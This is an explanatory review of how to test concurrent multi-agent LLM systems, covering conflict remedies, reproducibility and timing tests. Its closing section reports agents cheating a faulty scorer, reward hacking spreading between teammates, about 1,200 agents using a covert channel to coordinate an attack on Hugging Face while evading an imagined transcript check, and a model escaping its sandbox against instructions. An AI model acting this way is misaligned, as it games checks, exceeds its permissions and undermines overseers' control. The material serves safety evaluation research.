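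CoAgent, the researchers' method, puts the agents in a fixed order at the start but lets them work at the same time. If an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, the software notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected work. In the canary example, the software notified B that the version had changed, and B read it again and corrected one setting. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 seconds for a restart. If two writes happen in the wrong order, the software undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

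The fixed order keeps agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and B has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent responds to every change by the other, A sets *x* to 4, B sets *y* to 2, A sets *x* to 1, and they never stop. If A comes first in the order, only B receives notifications. The run then ends with *x* at 4 and *y* at 2, as it would if A had finished before B started.

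CoAgent used about 15% more tokens than agents working one at a time, and its success rate was about five points lower. Lyu and colleagues prove that CoAgent's runs are serially equivalent, but the proof assumes that agents judge notifications correctly. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

CoAgent also needs a description of what each tool reads and changes, and of how to reverse those changes. In a separate test, an agent wrote 25 such tools for a cluster and found a way to reverse all 12 that changed anything. Errors in the descriptions could let conflicts through, as with AsyncFC. CoAgent delays actions that can't be reversed, such as payments, until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

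Validation is much cheaper when conflicts are rare. In Khan's anomaly study, it added no detectable cost in most comparisons, and about 8% more tokens in one. He then varied how often agents had to redo their work, and found that

extra tokens ≈ 108% × abort rate

An abort rate of 0.1 thus adds about 11% to the token count and a rate of 0.9 adds about 97%, so each conflict causes roughly one piece of work to be repeated. Locks raised the cost by up to 1.6 times for GPT-4o and 2.3 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly where three agents depended on each other's results. Some of these figures leave out necessary work, because both methods dropped the reviewer's change in every session where an editor and a reviewer changed the same document.

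When many agents try to write to the same data, most of their attempts may fail. In a stress test of S-Bus and two ordinary databases, Khan recorded 427,308 rejections in 472,750 attempted writes (about 90%), and none of the accepted writes caused a structural race.

Validation also covers only the reads the software can observe. S-Bus observed 26% of the documents agents referred to in a given step. Recording the whole session raised the share, but Khan estimates that the record still covers less than 70% of the reading that influenced the agents. Data from the other reads could go out of date without triggering a rejection.

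Separate copies prevent agents from overwriting each other while they work. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system, CAID, in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for agents in a shared workspace and 57.2% for a single agent. But changes can merge without a conflict and still give the wrong result, as happens with code patches. In the canary example, A's repairs and B's new service would merge cleanly, but the canary would still have the bad version. Agents also can't each take a copy of a live cluster and merge it back later.

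For simple changes, the best remedy is often a tool that checks and writes in one operation. If the shop's agents had a tool that subtracts a sale from the current stock and rejects the sale if too few chairs are left, the record would end at 3 whichever sale was processed first, without long locks or repeated reasoning. Such a tool can't protect a plan that depends on many separate readings, such as a search for every faulty service in a cluster.

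### Testing how agents handle conflicts

Most of these remedies operate outside the model. Yang and colleagues also propose testing how well the model itself handles conflicts. They would measure whether an agent can anticipate a conflict from what it knows about the others' goals, detect one from signs such as a failed write, and resolve it by negotiating, backing off or asking someone to decide. They want the tests to vary how often agents compete for the same data, and to count wasted work as well as success, because a system with a 70% success rate might lose another 20% of its tasks to stale reads alone, which an ordinary score wouldn't show.

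Existing studies cover parts of this proposal. Lyu and colleagues' ten pairs come close to it, because the serial runs show which failures the overlap caused, and the researchers counted restarts and tokens. But CoAgent detects the conflict for the agent, so the 5 errors in 100 runs measure only how well the agent responds to a warning. The runs without coordination test agents without that help, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which of the three abilities the agent lacked.

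Other studies give some evidence on single abilities. Agents in ParallACT often anticipated conflicts, since they usually discussed the code they both had to change. Jiang and colleagues found that warning an agent to watch for page changes didn't help it detect them. Khan had 2 to 16 agents compete for one value, but to measure the overhead of validation rather than the agents' judgement.

A test could measure all three abilities in one run by scoring them separately. In the chair example, the harness could log whether B asks about other sales before starting, whether it notices that the stock has changed, and whether it corrects the record.

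## How can a test that depends on timing be repeated?

Suppose an evaluator runs the two chair-selling agents twice, and the stock ends at 3 in one run and at 6 in the other. The models may have written different text, the reads and writes may have happened in a different order, or a slow test machine may have delayed one of the agents. To find out which, the evaluator has to keep two of these factors constant and vary the third.

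### What each source of variation needs

An LLM scores every possible next token, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. The random numbers come from a generator that repeats its sequence if it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed reproduces a model's output only if the model, its input, the sampling settings and the numerical details of the computation also stay the same.

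To keep the order of events the same, the harness must control when every result, message and outside edit arrives. Each run must also use the same hardware, memory limits and software versions so that the machines don't vary.

The three sources also affect each other. A busy server can slow the model down, so a colleague's edit happens before a booking instead of after it. The model then reads something different and makes different tool calls. In the transcript, this looks like a change in the model's judgement, although the slow server caused it.

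### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The scores can still vary because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In an extreme example from a forum summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

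Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says that most providers' outputs vary mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, changes.

In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran 188 queries from the Berkeley leaderboard and found that changing the batch shape changed the model's function call for two of them. That is only about 1%, but if every call in a 30-call run carried the same independent risk, about 27% of runs would contain at least one changed call. In another test, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put a different token first, and the rest of the text diverged. The model was handling only one request, and the variation came from a software component that gave slightly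 different results each time.

Evaluators who run their own servers can fix this by accepting slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that gives the same result whatever the batch, with an average slowdown of 34%. The software also accepts a seed for each request, so runs above temperature zero are repeatable too. Qi and colleagues instead keep the protected request's position and padding constant. This adds less than 1% to the response time of ordinary batching, but the result is repeatable only for one combination of hardware, software and batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), deterministic inference is still largely confined to debugging and verification.

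Customers of a closed model can't make these changes, and some models don't accept a temperature setting. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore measures how often a repeated model call leads to the same action.

A fixed seed helps evaluators find the cause of a failure, but it gives only one sample of the agent's behaviour. To estimate how often the agent succeeds, they need many samples at the settings it will use when deployed.

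### Controlling time and delivery

A harness with a simulated clock, such as Gaia2's, moves from one scheduled event to the next and adds some simulated time for each model reply. Gaia2 adds the real time that generation took, so a busy provider can still change the order of events. Adding time at a fixed rate, such as one second per 100 tokens, removes this influence.

Tests with a simulated clock can detect missed deadlines and late reactions, but if the clock uses a fixed rate, the score no longer reflects the provider's real speed. Programs that actually run, such as a test suite the agent starts, take real time, so the harness needs a way to convert that to simulated time.

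With controlled delivery, the evaluator chooses an event and the condition that releases it, as Async-RBench's controller does with subagents' reports. For the Lisbon trip, the harness could move the meeting as soon as the agent has read the calendar. Every run then includes this risky timing, which might otherwise occur in one run in a hundred.

For the same reason, the resulting failure rate differs from the rate in everyday use. If the agent fails 40% of the runs in which the meeting moves at the wrong moment, and the meeting moves at that moment in 1% of real trips, these timing failures occur in 0.4% of trips. Controlled delivery also finds faults only in the orders of events that the designers thought of.

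### Recording and replaying a run

Harnesses can also save what the model and tools returned in one run and return the same results in the next. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) has developers mark each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. It saves the input and output each time the run passes one of these points. In a full replay, it returns every saved output, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. In a "cut-point" replay, it returns some saved outputs and runs the remaining steps with new code.

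In one recorded failure, a request to trade about $1,000 worth of shares led the tool to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a fix, Chronicle repeats the model's original call and runs the new version of the trading tool, which should block the order.

The replay tests correctly distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code for all six failures. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. The tests caught 51 of these changes, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. Most of the 141 did not change how the tool handled the one recorded input. The researchers simulated the model and wrote the failures, fixes and tests together, so the study shows that the method works but not how many real bugs it would catch.

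Replay stops working when the agent acts differently from the recorded run, because the recording contains responses only to the calls made in that run. Suppose the Lisbon agent read the calendar once in the recorded run and then booked. If a new version reads the calendar again before paying, the recording has no response for the second read. Repeating the first response would give the meeting time as 15:00, although the colleague had already moved it to 12:00, and the more careful agent would fail because of the replay.

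Chronicle stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls of one kind than in the recording. It doesn't detect when the agent makes the same calls in a different order, and it doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel, so it is of limited use for timing tests.

After the agent departs from the recording, the environment has to compute new responses, which requires a simulator or a copy of the data that the harness can restore. The model also generates all its later decisions anew, so one continuation isn't enough. Shah runs the continuation many times and compares how often each outcome occurs.

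This method can wrongly identify an early, harmless step as the cause of a failure, because repeating that step also lets the model redo every later decision. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. A timing test can avoid the problem by saving the state just before an event and running, say, 20 continuations with the event and 20 without it.

### Simulating the whole system

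In a deterministic simulation, one seed determines everything that happens, including tool results, delays, failures and the order of events. If one run in 10,000 fails, a developer can repeat it exactly by reusing its seed.

Developers usually have to replace the model with a program that gives fixed replies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes one such procedure for testing a scaffold. The developer first writes down a rule, such as that every user message reaches the model exactly once, and then builds a scripted model provider, a relay that injects faults, and a fake clock. The developer then records everything observable in each scenario, adds deliberate bugs until the tests catch each one, and checks that three runs produce byte-for-byte identical recordings.

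Parallel tool calls can make this comparison unreliable. If the harness saves results in the order they finish, the recordings differ from run to run, so the procedure stores them by call identifier. A timing test should also save the finishing order, because mistakes like the out-of-order steps Khan found in LangGraph don't show up in a log sorted by call identifier.

Simulations can reveal lost messages, duplicate orders and deadlocks over thousands of inexpensive runs. They don't test the model's judgement, because the developer scripts its replies. Simulated tools also omit any odd behaviour of the real tools that the developer didn't know about.

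### Injecting delays, duplicates and failures

Chaos engineering, which Netflix popularized, means deliberately causing failures in working systems to see whether the systems recover. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents, using sets of faults that evaluators can adjust.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark with seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, partial responses and outdated context. Each suitable tool step has the same chance of a fault, set between 0 and 50%, so longer tasks get a harsher test at the same setting. At 10%, the chance of at least one fault is 10% for a task with one such step and 65% for a task with ten. The benchmark generates faults from seeds and uses the same trial seeds for every method. But the random draw for each fault also depends on the method's name, so two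 methods may get different faults at the same step.

Some faults are informative only if the harness injects them at the right moment. If the harness drops a hotel's booking confirmation, the agent sees a timeout, and trying again books a second room. If the harness instead drops the request before it reaches the hotel, trying again is harmless. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so it should check for an existing booking before trying again. A harness can also deliver the same message twice, or replace a correct result with a plausible wrong one that raises no error.

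Injected faults show whether an agent recovers from a given problem, but not how often it will face one. Injecting faults into each tool independently is also unrealistic, because a real outage often affects several tools at once.

### Letting the tester choose the order

Software engineers search for timing faults more systematically with controlled concurrency testing. The program pauses before each important operation, and a scheduler chooses which thread continues. The scheduler saves its choices, so a developer can replay a failing run. *Fray* (2025), a tool for Java programs, has such a replay mode.

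Concurrent operations can usually run in far too many orders to test them all. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that random methods tend to find more bugs than systematic ones in large programs, and that Amazon and Microsoft have used controlled testing.

Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) introduced a random method called probabilistic concurrency testing in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*. It relies on the observation that most timing faults need only a few events to happen in a particular order. A fault's depth is the number of these ordering requirements. The Lisbon mistake has depth 2, because the colleague must move the meeting after the agent reads the calendar and before it books.

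To look for a fault of depth *d*, the scheduler does the following in each run:

1. It gives every thread a random priority.
2. It picks *d* − 1 steps at random as change points.
3. It always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. At a change point, it drops the current thread's priority below all the starting priorities.

With *n* threads and at most *k* steps in total, each run finds the fault with a probability of at least

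1 / (n · k^(d−1))

Here *k* is the total number of steps across all threads, whereas in the earlier formula for the number of interleavings it was the number of steps in one activity.

Suppose a fixed script replaces the model in the Lisbon trip, and the main agent, the subagent and the colleague (*n* = 3) take 50 steps between them (*k* = 50). With *d* = 2, the chance of finding the fault in each run is at least 1/(3 × 50), or 1/150. The chance of missing it in *r* runs is then at most (149/150)^r, which falls below 5% after 448 runs.

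A run that exposes the error might start with the agent at the highest priority. The agent reads the calendar, reaches the change point and drops to the lowest priority. The colleague then moves the meeting, and the agent books for the old time. If ten steps separate the reading from the booking, the change point can fall on any of them, so the actual chance of exposing the error is higher than the guaranteed minimum.

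Burckhardt and colleagues saw the same in real programs. Their method was guaranteed at least a 0.01% chance per run of finding a fault in the compression program PBZIP2, but it found the fault in 70% of runs. A million ordinary stress-test runs never found it. Choosing the next thread by a coin toss at every step also works badly. For one particular thread to take 20 steps before the other starts, the coin has to pick it 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs.

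The guarantee assumes that the program always does the same thing when its steps happen in the same order. But a model that samples its actions may read the calendar again in one run and not in the next. So the right order doesn't always produce the fault, and the steps the scheduler orders can change between runs.

If a seed fixes everything the model does, the agent behaves like an ordinary program, and the guarantee holds for that seed. If each run instead uses a new seed, and a share *q* of seeds produce an agent with a fault of depth *d*, the chance of finding such a fault is at least *q* / (n · k^(d−1)) per run. With *q* = 0.3, the Lisbon example would need about 1,500 runs instead of 448. But evaluators don't know *q* beforehand, and an agent run can take minutes and cost money. The depth may also be larger for agents, because each reply depends on everything the model has read so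 far.

Some recent tools combine agents with controlled testing, but they test ordinary programs rather than agents. In *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026), an agent reads a program's code and proposes a few ordering requirements that might trigger a fault. A scheduler enforces them and leaves all other choices to chance. This method found six previously unknown faults in two real projects. *ConCovUp* (Cai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write concurrent tests for C and C++ libraries.

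Khan came closer to searching the orders of agents' own actions. He used a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events, on an abstract system with two agents, at most two shared values and at most four operations. It found an example of each of four kinds of fault. But he assumed that an LLM always gives the same output for the same input, so the search shows that a fault can happen but not how often a real agent would cause it.

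Zhang and colleagues' approach may suit agents better than a random search because agent runs are expensive, and it reserves them for orders that look likely to cause failures. Evaluators can already enforce these orders through controlled delivery.

### Swapping events that should not matter

Evaluators can also look for timing faults without knowing the right answer. Because agents' exact outputs vary, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests checking relations that should hold between runs. For example, swapping the order of two independent events (ones that touch different data or only read it) should not change the outcome.

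In the Lisbon trip, the harness could deliver the flight prices before the hotel prices in half the runs and after them in the other half. Both searches only read data, so the final bookings should be equally good in either order. If the agent exceeds the budget more often when the flight prices come first, it is probably booking flights before the hotel prices arrive.

A single pair of runs proves little, because the agent might act differently even when the order stays the same, so the evaluator has to run each order many times and compare the success rates. A swap test also misses any mistake that the agent makes equally often in both orders.

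Four results can arrive in 24 orders, but evaluators rarely need all of them. *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016) describes how the relative order of a few events is often enough to expose a fault, wherever the other events fall. If the fault depends on just two results, any order and its exact reverse will expose it, because together they contain every pair both ways round. (The 2016 work counts such a fault as depth 2, because it counts the events, whereas Burckhardt and colleagues would count it as depth 1.)

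### How many runs are enough?

If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *r* independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^r

A fault that appears in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of showing up at least once in 100 runs, and it takes 299 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Even 60 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%. If a fault occurs only when a result arrives late, a sequential test can't reveal it, no matter how many times the test is run.

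To measure how concurrency affects an agent's performance, evaluators should compare its results task by task. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in the sequential version and 50 of 100 in the concurrent one. If the two versions used different tasks and concurrency made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time. If they used the same tasks, and the agent solved 15 only in the sequential version and 5 only in the concurrent one, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Pairing the results removes the noise from tasks that the agent always or never solves. If each task is run several times, the evaluator should first average its results within each version, because runs of the same task resemble each other.

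Averages can also hide an order in which the agent does badly. An agent that solves 80% of tasks in three orders and 20% in a fourth averages 65%. Evaluators should report the worst order's score beside the average. The lowest of several scores is partly bad luck, though. If an agent's true success rate is 70% in each of six orders, and each order gets 20 runs, the lowest score will typically be about 57%. Scoring the worst order again on fresh runs removes this bias.

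### Noise from the test machines

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much the machines affect a score. Its engineers noticed that up to 6% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks were failing because of errors in the test system, mostly unrelated to the model. Their system stopped a task the moment it exceeded its recommended memory, even briefly. They then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six resource settings:

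| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Increasing them further let the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory. For example, some models start a statistics task by installing large software packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they write any code. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

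Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the task. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the test setups match.

The number of trials running at once may also affect scores. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers were busier at some hours, but they measured neither effect. According to *HiveMind* (2026), coding agents typically can't recover when a call to the model fails partway through, so an evaluator who runs too many trials at once may exceed the provider's limits and lose whole runs, which could lower the score.

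Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources with Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Frontier models now rarely or never reach the limit, which reduces noise but removes the time pressure. A timing test needs that pressure, so it should set its deadlines on a simulated clock and allow plenty of real time.

Tests can also change from month to month. Buchanan, Linderman and Re point out in *Benchmarks as Software* that test environments drift as outside software changes. They also found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents. Evaluators who repeat a timing test later should therefore rerun the sequential baseline too.

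### A complete test for three tools and a subagent

Suppose a developer wants to test an agent that plans trips like the one to Lisbon. The agent has three tools, for the calendar, flights and hotels, and each can look things up and make changes. A subagent finds trains from the airport.

The user wants the cheapest trip that reaches the meeting on time, for at most €400. One flight lands at 10:10 and costs €210, and another lands at 13:10 and costs €150. A room costs €180. If the meeting is at 15:00, the later flight is the better choice, but if it is at 12:00, only the earlier one will do. The test has six conditions:

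| Condition | Meeting time | Delay of calendar, flights, hotels, subagent | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential baseline | 12:00 from the start | None, and the agent waits for the subagent | None |
| Delay A | 12:00 from the start | 5, 20, 35, 50 seconds | None |
| Delay B | 12:00 from the start | 50, 35, 20, 5 seconds | None |
| Change A | Moves from 15:00 to 12:00 right after the agent first reads it | As in delay A | None |
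| Change B | As in change A | As in delay B | None |
| Lost reply | 12:00 from the start | As in delay A | The first flight booking succeeds, but the agent sees a timeout |

The correct final bookings are the same in every condition. If the agent requests everything at once, the results arrive in opposite orders under the two sets of delays. In the change conditions, the meeting moves only once, so an agent that reads the calendar again before paying will always see the new time.

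A run passes if the traveller ends up with one flight that lands in time for the meeting, one room, a total of at most €400 and one correct calendar entry. Serial equivalence would be too lenient here because it would accept a booking on the late flight, which an agent would also have made if it had finished booking the trip before the colleague moved the meeting.

The developer first checks the harness with two scripted agents. A careful script rereads the calendar before paying and looks for an existing booking after a timeout, so it should pass all six conditions. A careless script does neither, so it should pass the first three and fail the last three. Any other result means the harness has a bug.

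The real agent then plans 40 versions of the trip, which differ in cities, times and prices. It plans each version five times in each condition, for 200 runs per condition and 1,200 in total. A fault with a 1% chance of occurring in each run has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs.

The model runs at the temperature it will have in deployment, and the simulated clock advances one second per 100 tokens. A script replaces the subagent so that its reports don't vary, and a smaller set of runs with the real subagent tests whether the script makes the task easier. The harness runs all six conditions of a trip close together, in random order and on identical machines. It repeats runs that fail because of an outage and reports how many it repeated. It also grades every condition with the same checks, since STALE's first results showed that using different checks can create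 false failures.

For each trip, the developer subtracts one condition's success rate from another's, then averages the differences over the 40 trips. Delay A minus the baseline gives the effect of delay. Change A minus delay A gives the effect of stale information, because the delays and the correct bookings are the same in both. Delay A minus delay B is a swap test, and the lost-reply condition minus delay A gives the effect of the missing confirmation. The developer reruns the condition with the lowest score before reporting that score.

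If the agent scored 90% in the baseline, 86% in delay A and 45% in change A, delay would have lowered its score by 4 points and stale information by another 41. The developer should then make the agent read the calendar again before it pays, since a faster model would recover at most a few points.

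## Do safety findings from single runs hold for many agents at once?

A safety evaluation measures how often an agent does something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a task or breaking into a computer system. Evaluators usually run the agent many times, each time in a separate sandbox (a closed-off test environment), and take the share of bad runs as the agent's rate of bad behaviour. To predict what will happen in deployment, they treat deployment as many more independent runs of the same kind.

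Even if the runs are independent, a large deployment will contain behaviour that a small test misses. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 runs. A test of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching it, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 runs goes wrong is about 70%. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, calculate that even 30 runs without harm are compatible with a harm rate of about 11%. At that rate, 1,200 independent agents would produce about 130 harmful runs.

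### When runs affect each other

Two runs are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the outcome of the other. A common cause, such as a broken tool, can make many runs fail together. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, an outage makes all 1,200 copies of an agent misbehave. Each copy still misbehaves on an average of 1 day in 1,000, but the developer may see no misbehavior for years and then 1,200 cases at once.

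If agents influence each other, the average rate changes too. A single-run test measures how often an agent misbehaves when it hasn't seen another agent do so. Suppose that rate is 1 in 1,000, but the rate among agents that have seen another misbehave is 50%. If 1,200 agents can all see each other, there is a 70% chance that at least one misbehaves on its own, and about half of the rest then follow. The expected number of bad runs is about 420, whereas the single-run rate correctly gives 1.2 for agents working alone.

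In theory, testing agents separately can miss a danger. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe alone, because one never makes a request and the other halts on every input it gets when alone. Together they are unsafe. The proof shows that such pairs can exist but doesn't show that they are common among real agents.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

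In July 2026, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a given software vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test assumed that each agent would work alone, without internet access, on a task that had a solution. All of these assumptions were wrong for some of the agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened in the test. The three investigators from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. Within five days they sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts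 AI models and datasets.

The agents tried to fool ExploitGym's automatic scorer, usually because their own task was impossible, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. They put much of their effort into evading a transcript check that OpenAI had never implemented. They had mistakenly inferred this check from the ExploitGym paper, and they passed the mistake on to later agents.

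METR concludes that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that could benefit only the other agents. A single-agent test can't reveal this behaviour because it includes no other agents to help.

Agents also used each other's behaviour to justify their own. One recognized that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Agents occasionally restrained each other. When one asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first dropped the idea. But the investigators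 found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

These figures don't show how likely a typical agent is to join an attack. METR's transcripts cover only agents that interacted with the board, many of which were already looking for ways to cheat. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved and made errors in the analysis. They couldn't query the main one, an unreleased research model, so they couldn't test what it would have done alone.

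In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

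Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes used improvised channels to contact other agents during training, and that training had reinforced this behavior. Models trained differently may be less likely to do the same.

The test settings mattered too. In follow-up experiments with the scaffold and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the agents in these experiments could contact each other.

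### Long runs by a single agent

An agent acting alone can also break rules in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark and had been told to post its results only in Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up at this point.

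Short tests give a model little time to keep trying after it meets an obstacle. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable outcome even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. But OpenAI gives no rates for short and long runs, so we can't tell how much length matters.

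Long runs are riskier even if the agent behaves the same way throughout, because small risks add up. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking a rule each hour has a 38% chance of breaking at least one over two days. An agent that gradually forgets its instructions would do worse.

### The same models alone and in teams

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of other agents from the effects of long runs and failed sandboxes. Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

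When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given this sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. Comparisons of single agents with groups can therefore be misleading if their instructions differ even slightly.

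Seeing a teammate cheat had a separate and larger effect. Agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. The share of agents that cheated rose with the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
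| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. By Wang and colleagues' method, seeing no cheats in 84 cases is still compatible with a cheating rate of about 4%. The difference between models may not carry over to other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

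Catching cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially if the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

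Several results suggest that the spread of cheating has limits. Team size alone didn't lead to more cheating. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of the others. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

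Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, and set up one agent in each network to cheat. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after this to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These networks contain far less evidence than 3,072 separate runs would, because agents in the same network influence each other. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as

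n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of agents, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same group. If ρ were 0.1, the 3,072 agents would provide about as much information as 116 independent runs. This helps explain why Vaid could not tell whether cheating spreads further in networks with random links (34%) than in those where an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other (26%).

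### Isolation, run length or interaction?

If OpenAI's sandboxes had worked in the July incident, the agents could not have contacted each other or reached Hugging Face. But many deployed agents share a workspace or exchange messages by design. Vaid's agents had permission to read the team's record, and cheating spread among them without any failure of isolation.

Long runs better explain part of the incident. OpenAI's long-running model left its sandbox without encouragement from other agents, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the message board. But run length doesn't explain why hundreds of agents changed course at about the same time. They had started on different days, yet most turned to Hugging Face within hours of another agent reporting a breakthrough there. Many of Vaid's agents also cheated after seeing a single example, even though they were working on short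 programming problems.

The evidence therefore supports an effect of interaction, but not necessarily of concurrency. Vaid's agents read work from the previous round, so a sequential test could reproduce the effect by showing a single agent the same record. The effect might not even require a teammate, since 72 of 84 agents repeated a cheat that Vaid presented as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. When agents take turns, their order can also matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that reordering the same agents, all based on a small Llama model, shifted their approval rates by up to 59 percentage points.

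In the July incident, messages stayed on the board after their senders had finished, so agents could influence others that started later. Working at the same time made some things easier, such as dividing tasks and answering questions, but neither METR nor OpenAI measured how much of the harm depended on agents working at the same time.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same tasks in five conditions:

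| Condition | What the agent can read | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, short run | Its own task | Baseline |
| Alone, long run | Its own task | With the short run: effect of length |
| Recorded messages, long run | A fixed set of other agents' messages | With the long run alone: effect of reading them |
| In turn, long runs | A board that earlier agents have written on | With recorded messages: effect of a shared, growing record |
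| Together, long runs | A board that all agents are using at once | With taking turns: effect of concurrency |

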